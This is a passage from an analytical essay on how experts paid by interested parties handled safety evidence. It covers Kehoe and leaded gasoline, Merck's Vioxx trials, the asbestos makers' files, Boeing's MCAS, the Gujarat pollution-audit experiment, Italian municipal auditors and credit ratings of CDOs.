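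Patterson inferred the preindustrial figure from geochemistry, since nobody could measure the air of the distant past. Later work supports its rough size. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that leaded gasoline at its peak raised lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the expected natural level. But such a large increase doesn't prove that anyone is ill. Evidence about health was needed to settle whether people had adapted to the extra lead, as Kehoe thought, or had damage that physicians couldn't detect, as Patterson suspected.

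### Children's teeth and the end of leaded gasoline

Herbert Needleman, a physician, found a way to measure children's past exposure to lead by testing the baby teeth they had shed. Lead stays in the teeth but leaves the blood, so a blood test at age seven can miss what a child absorbed at two. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on tests of IQ, speech and language, although none had shown signs of lead poisoning. He adjusted for social and economic differences, because poorer children tend to have both more lead and lower scores. No such adjustment is perfect, but researchers in other countries found similar results.

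Liza Gross describes the response in a profile published with Needleman's *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008). The psychologist Claire Ernhart criticized his study in a journal and before the EPA, which reviewed the work and confirmed his findings. In 1991 she and another psychologist, both of whom had testified as experts for the lead industry, accused him of scientific misconduct. The lawyer who filed the complaint worked for a firm with links to Ethyl. After a two-day hearing, a University of Pittsburgh committee unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. Gross's account is sympathetic to Needleman, and critics with industry funding can still be right about a study's flaws. Studies elsewhere repeated his results, which is better evidence for them than the committee's verdict on his conduct.

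Americans had started removing lead from gasoline before his main study appeared. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants. General Motors wanted to meet this requirement with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so new cars began to need unleaded fuel in 1975. The EPA also ordered refineries to reduce the lead in gasoline. Ethyl sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court ruled that the law allowed precautions without proof of actual harm. This contradicted Kehoe's premise 3, but removing most of the lead took catalytic converters as well as the EPA's rule.

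The phase-out also tested one of Kehoe's claims. He had said that people took in up to 20 times as much lead from food and drink as from the air. If the lead in food and drink had been natural, removing lead from gasoline should have made only a small difference. Instead, average blood lead in American children fell 76%, from 15 micrograms per deciliter in 1978 to 3.6 in the 1990s. Manufacturers also reduced lead in paint and food cans in these years, so gasoline doesn't account for all of the drop. But Kehoe's comparison had left out the fact that exhaust was also adding lead to food and dust.

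The EPA cut the limit to 0.1 grams per gallon in 1986, and the United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* summarizes the present view that no level of lead is safe.

### What Kehoe believed

Two of Kehoe's contemporaries clearly said less in public than they privately believed. Frederick Flinn, who studied leaded gasoline for Ethyl, wrote to a government official that he was convinced there was "some hazard" and asked him to keep the remark confidential. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who also consulted for Ethyl, agreed in a letter that lead had no place in the body but feared that progress couldn't continue under restrictions based on that principle. He had also written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*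 supporting a claim of "complete safety".

Neither Needleman nor Kovarik quotes anything comparable from Kehoe, whom Needleman portrays as having unlimited confidence. In 1966 Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether other medical experts agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. Kehoe answered that few would be as certain as he was, and that nobody alive had more experience in the field. When a journal asked him the year before whether it should publish Patterson's paper, he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that everyone could see the faults. If Kehoe had feared that Patterson was right, he would more likely have tried to stop the paper.

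Other evidence is less favorable to Kehoe. He told Muskie that lead in Cincinnati's air had declined. According to Needleman, he didn't mention that the early samples had come disproportionately from industrial sites, which could have produced the decline by itself. He had also seen the lead in the Mexican dishes and proceeded as though it didn't matter. Both omissions served his employers, but he might have made them without meaning to deceive anyone if he was sure of his conclusion.

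Kovarik depicts Kehoe as part of a system for protecting a profitable poison, and he documents the system well. But his best evidence of deliberate deception concerns what Midgley and other company men said about alternative fuels, and it doesn't establish what Kehoe thought about lead in the blood. Kovarik also suggests that the idea of a natural balance between lead intake and output may have come from Midgley. If so, Kehoe began his research with a theory that suited the company, then spent forty years as the main judge of whether it was true.

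Nobody can prove that Kehoe's was a case of motivated belief, but that fits these facts better than concealment does.

 

The company's choice of scientist may have mattered as much as his motives. General Motors first offered the work to Henderson, who refused because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow, and Kehoe then accepted it. As with the brokerage houses and their optimistic analysts, hiring alone could have produced favorable research.

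The surviving record can't show whether Kehoe would have reached the same conclusions if his research had been publicly funded. It also can't show how much earlier an independent laboratory would have detected the harm, because independent research on leaded gasoline largely stopped for forty years after 1926.

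## Internal safety knowledge in the Vioxx, asbestos and Boeing 737 MAX cases

Merck, the asbestos manufacturers and Boeing had measurements that pointed to danger, whereas hardly anyone before the 1960s took the measurements that could have exposed the harm from leaded gasoline. Lawsuits and official inquiries later made the companies' files public, so we can trace what each company measured, who saw the result, where it stopped being passed on, and what outsiders could have known before the files were released.

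### The heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

Merck designed Vioxx (the brand name of rofecoxib) to relieve pain without damaging the stomach. Older anti-inflammatory drugs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers. Vioxx mostly blocked COX-2. It went on sale in 1999 and reached sales of $2.5 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

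In 2000 Merck completed a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Those given Vioxx took 50 mg a day, twice the maximum recommended for long-term use. They had fewer serious stomach problems, but 17 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 people taking naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, much as aspirin does. The paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November described the result as a lower risk with naproxen.

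The risk of heart attack with Vioxx was 4.25 times the risk with naproxen, with a 95% interval of 1.39 to 17.37 (roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data). If Vioxx was harmless, as the second explanation held, naproxen must have prevented about 76% of heart attacks (1 − 1/4.25), whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. But there were so few heart attacks that chance could have exaggerated the difference. At the bottom of the interval, naproxen needed to prevent only 28%, so Merck's explanation was strained but possible.

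The paper left out three more heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) calculated in *Expression of Concern*, a notice from the journal's editors, that including these heart attacks raised the ratio to 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13). Naproxen would then have needed to prevent at least 40% of heart attacks to explain the difference.

The three patients also had no medical reason to take aspirin. The paper had suggested that the extra risk was confined to people who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts, so a doctor could have concluded that Vioxx was safe for everyone else. Adding the three missing cases raised the count among everyone else from 9 heart attacks against 4 to 12 against 4, and the ratio from 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) to 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78). Both intervals include 1, so neither count is enough to conclude that these patients were in danger or that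 they were safe.

A memo dated July 5, 2000, which lawyers subpoenaed, showed that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. Merck replied that the heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, a VIGOR investigator who didn't work for Merck, defended the cut-off in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that researchers mustn't change the rules later, and that four and five times the risk are essentially the same.

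He was right about the statistics, since the two intervals overlap almost completely. But he also explained that the trial stopped counting heart problems earlier than stomach problems, so the paper counted the drug's benefit for longer than its harm. He called this unfortunate, and said the investigators outside Merck hadn't heard about the extra heart attacks until six months after publication.

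The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posted the extra cases on its website in February 2001, as CMAJ pointed out, and the journal's editors learned of them that year. The editors objected only in 2005 because they had assumed until then that the authors hadn't known about the cases in time to include them.

Outsiders soon analyzed the public data. Mukherjee (2001) compared the annual heart attack rate among Vioxx patients in the VIGOR trial, 0.74%, with the 0.52% rate among people who took a placebo in other trials, and called for caution and more trials. The comparison was weak because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart attacks.

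Three years later, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) tested the naproxen explanation. In observational studies, people taking naproxen had about 14% fewer heart attacks, a reduction far too small to explain the VIGOR result. In trials completed by the end of 2000, the relative risk of heart attack with Vioxx was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) compared with all the alternatives combined, with little sign that it depended on whether the alternative was naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. With only 52 heart attacks, these trials couldn't rule out a moderate difference between the alternatives.

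### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, and these trials did have placebo groups. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) compared what Merck's statisticians found with what the company told the FDA.

The comparison depends on which deaths the analysis counts. An on-treatment analysis counts only deaths that occur while patients are taking the drug or shortly afterward. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all deaths among the patients assigned to each group, even those who had stopped taking the pills. If a drug slowly damages the heart, a patient might feel ill, stop taking it and die from the damage two months later. The on-treatment analysis would leave out his death, although the drug caused it.

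In April 2001, a Merck statistician ran an intention-to-treat analysis of two of the trials and found 34 deaths among 1,069 people assigned to Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 assigned to placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 2.99 (confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). In July, Merck sent the FDA a report that used different rules for the two trials and counted 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. Merck concluded in the report that the deaths showed no specific increase in risk.

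Even these weaker figures worried the FDA. In December it asked whether the boards protecting the patients knew about the deaths in one trial and had considered whether the other should continue. Merck answered that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Merck hadn't told the local ethics boards about the deaths, and the continuing trial had no independent safety board.

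On-treatment analysis is appropriate when a drug does harm only while people are taking it, because deaths long afterward then mostly add noise. But this doesn't justify Merck's reply to the FDA. The company had prepared slides for an internal meeting the month before, covering these two trials and a third, which showed that the risk of death with Vioxx was about two and a half times as high by either method. The probability of so large a difference by chance was 1.5% with on-treatment analysis and 0.1% with intention-to-treat.

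The trial continued for about two more years, during which another 20 people assigned to Vioxx and 12 assigned to placebo died. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis. The published papers on the two trials, in 2004 and 2005, reported deaths without statistical tests and called Vioxx "well tolerated". Gurkirpal Singh of Stanford University, who found the results on an FDA web page, told KFF Health News that they had not been disclosed before (*2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx*).

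Richard Kronmal saw the documents because he had worked as a paid expert for people suing Merck. The most damaging numbers are Merck's own, so they don't depend on his judgment. In his analysis of the final data, the increase in deaths was smaller but still clear, with a hazard ratio of 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33).

### When the danger became visible, and Merck's defense

Joseph Ross and colleagues tried to work out when a careful analyst with all of Merck's data would have noticed the danger. They pooled 30 trials comparing Vioxx with a placebo and calculated the risk of death or a clot-related event, such as a heart attack or stroke, as the data accumulated.

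| Data up to | Risk with Vioxx relative to placebo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The signal appeared more than three years before the withdrawal, but it was weaker than VIGOR had suggested. Repeatedly checking growing data also makes an apparent effect more likely to show up by chance, so the June 2001 result alone wouldn't have been conclusive. Merck told MDedge (*Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*) that the analysis used flawed methods, and every author had at some time consulted for plaintiffs. Outsiders couldn't have produced this table because six of the trials were unpublished and US law didn't yet require companies to register trials and report their results.

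People without access to Merck's files might have found the signal in medical records. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* later applied two methods to British patient data. Comparing current users of Vioxx with past users showed an 18% higher risk of serious heart and circulatory events, detectable three years after the launch. Comparing each patient's use of the drug around the time of an event with the same patient's use at other times showed an 83% higher risk, detectable two years after the launch. The two estimates of the size of the risk differ considerably.

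Merck's APPROVe trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, ended the dispute. The 2,586 participants took either 25 mg a day or a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 46 people in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group had clot-related events, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). The outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004.

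The paper also reported that the risk became apparent only after 18 months, which would have helped Merck in lawsuits by people who had taken Vioxx for a few weeks. But *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, found a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73) for a narrower group of events, and that ratio changed little over time.

Merck's directors commissioned a review by John Martin, a former federal judge. The 20-month review cost about $21 million and found no basis for the claim that senior managers had knowingly put patients at risk. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong, Martin Report Says* describes his finding that Merck's scientists sincerely believed naproxen explained the VIGOR result and thought a placebo trial to test this would be unethical. FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*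 reports that he also criticized public statements that played down the danger.

A lawyer outside the case told the Los Angeles Times that lawyers in Martin's position aren't paid to be impartial. Some of Merck's critics weren't paid to be impartial either. In *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), Krumholz, Ross and colleagues accused Merck of obscuring the risk. The company's lawyer, Ted Mayer, replied that plaintiffs were paying Harlan Krumholz and his assistants about $300,000. Another co-author, David Egilman, has made similar accusations against Metropolitan Life over asbestos.

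Mayer also argued that about 60 trials before approval had found no significant excess of clots. Krumholz and his co-authors answered that an FDA reviewer had noticed more clots with Vioxx than with placebo in six-week studies, and that the trials were too short and left out the patients most at risk. Mayer and Krumholz can both be right, because a small trial can easily miss a real danger. Merck had won most of the jury trials by then, but later in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault.

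### The asbestos manufacturers' files

On October 1, 1935, Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, an attorney at its larger competitor Johns-Manville, about a trade magazine that wanted to publish something on asbestosis. "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," Simpson wrote. Brown agreed that the disease should "receive the minimum of publicity".

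These are the most famous letters in the history of asbestos, and people usually read them as quoted extracts. *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of extracts, wrongly identifies Simpson as the head of Johns-Manville. *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*, an episode of the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* with links to another law firm, presents the letters as coordinated suppression.

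Historians disagree about how much the letters prove, and many of them have testified for one side or the other. Barry Castleman, who has often appeared for plaintiffs, treats the letters as part of a long cover-up. Historians on the defense side reply that asbestosis was no secret. A British government survey published in 1930 had found it in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers examined. Brown also told Simpson that any article the magazine ran should use American data, because the disease seemed to be milder in the United States. He may well have believed this, since the insurance doctor Anthony Lanza had told him so.

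The letters prove that two executives knew of a real disease and wanted people in their industry to read less about it. The letters don't mention cancer. The two men could not have hidden the disease from doctors who read medical journals, but most asbestos workers didn't read those journals.

Evidence about cancer came from the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. In 1936 Johns-Manville and other manufacturers began paying its director, Leroy Gardner, to expose animals to asbestos dust. Under the agreement, the companies owned the results and would decide whether and how to publish them. In 1943 Gardner told Johns-Manville that 9 of 11 mice that had breathed long asbestos fibers had lung tumors.

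The experiment was small and lacked proper controls, as Gardner recognized, and some strains of mice often develop lung tumors anyway. He asked a government cancer council for money to repeat it with unexposed mice of the same strain for comparison, but did not receive the money, and he died in 1946.

His successor, Arthur Vorwald, finished a report in September 1948, and Brown sent it to the other sponsors with his comments. In a confidential reply, now in the document archive ToxicDocs (1948), the manufacturer Keasbey & Mattison accepted an invitation to discuss it over lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom that November. The sponsors decided that the passages on cancer should be removed. A year later, someone was still writing to Brown to ask when and where the report would appear (ToxicDocs, 1949). When Vorwald published it in 1951, he left out the tumors.

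Johns-Manville knew by 1949 that seven of its workers had asbestosis. Its medical director, Kenneth Smith, described their cases in a report to the company that year, and again in his 1957 talk to life insurers. He wrote in the report that nobody had told the men their diagnosis and that nobody should while they still felt well. He testified in 1976 that he had urged the company in the early 1950s to put warning labels on its products, and that it had refused because labels might hurt sales. By then he had good reason to say he had tried to warn people. But the 1949 report doesn't depend on his memory, and it is hard to reconcile with what he told the insurers.

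The physician Irving Selikoff bypassed the companies by finding workers through their union. In 1964 he and his colleagues published a study of 632 insulation workers named in union records in New York and New Jersey. The list included everyone who was a member at the end of 1942, and the researchers traced them for 20 years. Unlike Smith, Selikoff could count men who had quit, fallen ill or died.

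If the insulators had died at the same rates as American men in general, 6 or 7 would have died of cancer of the lung or its lining, but 45 did. Smoking couldn't explain an excess this large. If smokers have ten times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, half of American men smoked and every insulator did, the insulators' risk would be 10 / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), or about 1.8 times the average. Selikoff found nearly seven times the average.

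The manufacturers had payrolls and pension lists and could have done this arithmetic years earlier. One of them, Turner Brothers in Britain, more or less had. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll, helped by the company's own doctor, used records from its asbestos factory to show that men with at least 20 years' exposure had suffered 11 deaths from lung cancer when fewer than 1 was expected. The company's directors tried to stop publication and failed, so from then on any doctor or manufacturer who followed the literature could have known about the risk.

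### The 737 MAX and the slow pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor was wrong, it could push the nose down in normal flight, stop when the pilot corrected it, then start again five seconds later.

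Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, the safeguards a system needs depend on how bad its failure would be. A "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" one must be rarer than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds.

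In 2012 Boeing used a simulator to test how quickly pilots reacted to a false activation. The typical reaction took about four seconds, but in one case the pilot needed more than ten, and Boeing's engineers recorded that the result would have been catastrophic. The crash risk therefore depends on how often crews are that slow. If a false activation happened once in 100,000 hours and 1 crew in 100 reacted that slowly, the plane would crash from this cause about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

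A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes found that Boeing hadn't told the FAA about the slow reaction, although it stayed in internal documents for years. At least four of the Boeing employees who knew about it were authorized to act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid these representatives, but they were supposed to look after the FAA's interests. The FAA has long delegated certification work this way because it has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner. By late 2016, it had handed 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing's staff.

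The ten-second test is limited evidence because it used an early version of MCAS that worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, instead of 0.6. Boeing's tests of pilots' reactions didn't reproduce a failed sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and displayed misleading speeds and altitudes. So Boeing never measured how quickly a confused crew would respond to the failure that later occurred. FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key FAA engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed told government auditors that they hadn't known.

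Boeing had a large stake in those officials' decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Later in 2016, he saw the low-speed version of MCAS misbehave in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he didn't correct what he had told them.

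Airlines and their pilots therefore had no way to know about the danger. When MCAS activated falsely on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on October 28, 2018, the crew had never heard of the system. They regained control by switching off the motor that moves the tail, with help from another pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The near miss could have revealed the danger, but the crew's written report omitted the most important details. The same plane took off the next morning with a different crew and crashed, killing 189 people.

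That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes, assuming a fleet of about 4,800 planes and a 45-year lifetime. That is one crash per 14,400 plane-years if every plane flew the whole time. Only about 300 were flying then, so the estimate implied a less than 1% chance of another crash in the next four months. That may be why waiting for new software seemed acceptable.

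But the MAX had already crashed once in fewer than 200 plane-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash that early was little more than 1%. The FAA had since told pilots how to respond, which justified expecting fewer crashes, but hardly 70 times fewer. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its crew had switched off the motor too, but the plane was going so fast that they couldn't turn the tail by hand.

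In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in return for deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Forkner, in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and the Justice Department then agreed to drop the charge in exchange for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, though he said he disagreed with the decision to drop the charge. Victims' families asked an appeals court to revive the case, but at the start of 2026 Boeing had no criminal conviction over the crashes.

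### Concealment, motivated belief and lost knowledge

Johns-Manville's handling of asbestosis is the clearest case of concealment. Its medical director had diagnosed the disease, but the company didn't tell the men who had it, and it sold asbestos without warnings until 1964. It is less clear how the company judged the cancer risk. The sponsors of the Saranac research hid a result they may have thought was peculiar to the mice, but they also did not want to find out whether it was.

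Merck's reason for playing down Vioxx's risk probably changed between 2000 and 2001. The naproxen theory looks like motivated belief, because it fitted the early data just well enough and suited the company. Merck also kept running a long placebo trial with an outside safety board, which would have been strange if its managers were sure the drug was dangerous. Its handling of the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials was much closer to concealment. By December 2001, Merck's own analyses made chance a poor explanation for those deaths. The company still gave the FDA that explanation and withheld the analyses, even if the managers responsible may have persuaded themselves that the deaths meant nothing.

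The Boeing case is mostly an example of knowledge failing to reach the people who needed it. One group of engineers knew about the pilot's slow response, another had made MCAS stronger, and the officials who set the training requirements knew neither fact. Concealment also played a part, as Forkner's silence after the simulator session and Boeing's later admission show. Boeing had a stake in avoiding simulator training, so its staff had little reason to bring these facts together.

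Except for asbestosis, the earliest internal evidence in these cases was thin: 17 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 on the comparison drug, a study of 11 mice exposed to asbestos, and one test pilot who responded slowly in a 737 MAX simulator. None of it proved the danger, so it isn't enough to credit the companies with an accurate private estimate of the risk at that point. But each result was a good reason to run another test, and the people who could have ordered one worked for companies that would lose money if it went badly.

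## What independent checking does to interested experts

A company that would lose money on a bad test result can pay an outsider to run the test, and the law often requires it to. But an outsider whom the company picks and pays also has a stake in the result, because the company may drop him after a harsh report. How reliable his report is depends on who chooses him, who pays him, what he is allowed to see, whether anyone checks his work, and what happens when he reports bad news.

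A single weakness can make a check ineffective, even if it is sound in other respects. An inspector with no ties to a factory will still learn little if he has to book his visit in advance and the manager runs the filters only on that day. The Boeing employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA had the opposite problem, because they had access to the company's test results but were also paid by the company.

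### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire environmental auditors. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and hardly used them.

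Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They started with 633 plants that seemed to need an audit and randomly assigned half to new rules. They then dropped the plants in both groups that turned out not to need one, which left 473, mostly textile factories. Of these, 233 came under the new rules for two years.

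| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | In practice, almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| What the auditor gained by accuracy | Nothing extra | In the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors, 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

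The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also made surprise visits to a sample of ordinary plants, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles in boiler smoke met the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Because pollution varies from day to day, an honest auditor and a college could easily get different readings, but these differences would go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

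The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the drop. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with the colleges' measurements, the difference between the two systems was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive by itself.

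Moore and colleagues' flat-fee agents slanted even their private valuations, which suggests motivated belief. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, seem to have known how to measure pollution and to have done so when it was profitable. Sincere misjudgment wouldn't produce so many readings just under a legal limit.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the ordinary ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few ordinary plants with extreme readings enlarge the estimate, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

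The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

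Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment offers only indirect evidence of how much each contributed. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, auditors' readings at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the money mattered. Auditors at ordinary plants also seem to have become more accurate after a college had checked one of their clients. The changes probably depended on one another. Without the repeat measurements, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. If plants had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would have kept winning work.

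The researchers had a stake in the outcome, since they had helped design the new rules. They also promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the study's funders. But random assignment and outside measurements left them little room to slant the main results. It is less certain that the improvement would last, since two years is a short time and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

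### Italian mayors and their auditors

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of the choice of checker. Mayors used to pick the professional auditors who must approve their municipalities' accounts, but in 2011 the national government replaced their choice with a lottery. Each municipality switched when its auditor's term ran out, between 2012 and 2015, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare municipalities that had switched with those still waiting.

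Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both figures were about 1% or less. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by pursuing people whom mayors had previously allowed to avoid it, and didn't cut spending.

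These results measure money rather than accuracy, since nobody audited the same books a second time. Besides changing who chose the auditors, the lottery ended their hope of reappointment and brought many new people into the job. Still, the auditors had the same duties as before, and the effects were largest where mayors had probably had the most influence over them.

### Credit ratings before 2008

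Credit rating agencies also work for the people they check. The three largest, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, grade debt on a scale that starts at AAA for the safest. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the early 1970s the borrower, called the issuer, has usually chosen the agency and paid its fee.

For ordinary corporate bonds, this arrangement has worked fairly well. Moody's has calculated average default rates for each grade from 1920 onward, and companies with lower grades have defaulted more often. Fewer than 1% of companies with its top grade have defaulted within five years.

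The same agencies failed badly on collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank made a CDO by pooling debts and selling claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche took the first losses, so investors at the top lost money only if a large part of the pool defaulted. In the worst cases, the pool consisted of bonds that depended on risky mortgages. S&P put the chance that an AAA tranche would default within five years at 0.12%. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times S&P's estimate.

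According to Fideres, a consultancy, CDOs made from asset-backed securities (which include mortgage bonds) that S&P rated AAA in 2006 defaulted at 5,000 times the predicted rate. Since no more than 100% can default, the predicted rate must have been 0.02% or less. A tiny change in that prediction would change the ratio a great deal, but the ratings were still terribly calibrated.

### Incentives, models and missing experience

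Issuers also paid for the corporate ratings, so payment by the issuer can't be the whole explanation. But the agencies probably had more at stake with CDOs, because a handful of investment banks kept returning with new ones, whereas thousands of companies issue bonds and few of them matter much to an agency.

Banks could also show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that rated it highest. Suppose three honest agencies each have an independent 30% chance of giving a borderline deal an AAA rating. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Investors would then see mostly the favorable mistakes. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge up front, so that their fees would depend less on whether the bank liked the rating.

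Requiring two ratings wouldn't necessarily have helped. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than tranches rated by only one of them. They concluded that rating shopping alone couldn't explain this, and the result is consistent with agencies also relaxing their standards to keep up with each other. However, the evidence is mixed, because among CDOs made from asset-backed securities, the agencies were more likely to have downgraded tranches with a single rating by January 2008.

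Comparisons between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings show more directly that payment matters. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues summarize, compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Moody's began charging issuers a few years before S&P did, and John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) used this difference to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors still paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, but it is hard to see why a change in who pays should alter an honest estimate of risk.

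At one credit rating agency, a ratings team graded each new CDO and a surveillance team examined it again afterwards. Both used the same model, but the ratings team dealt with the banks and had to bring in business. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the two teams' figures for 355 CDOs, all from within 180 days of the original rating.

The surveillance team assumed a stronger tendency for the debts to default together in 59% of cases, and a weaker one in 39%. It rated the debts' quality at least one notch (the smallest step on the scale) lower in 37% of cases and at least one notch higher in 10%. The gap remained in CDOs whose pools were nearly complete when the agency rated them, and in those from before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007, so new information doesn't easily explain it.

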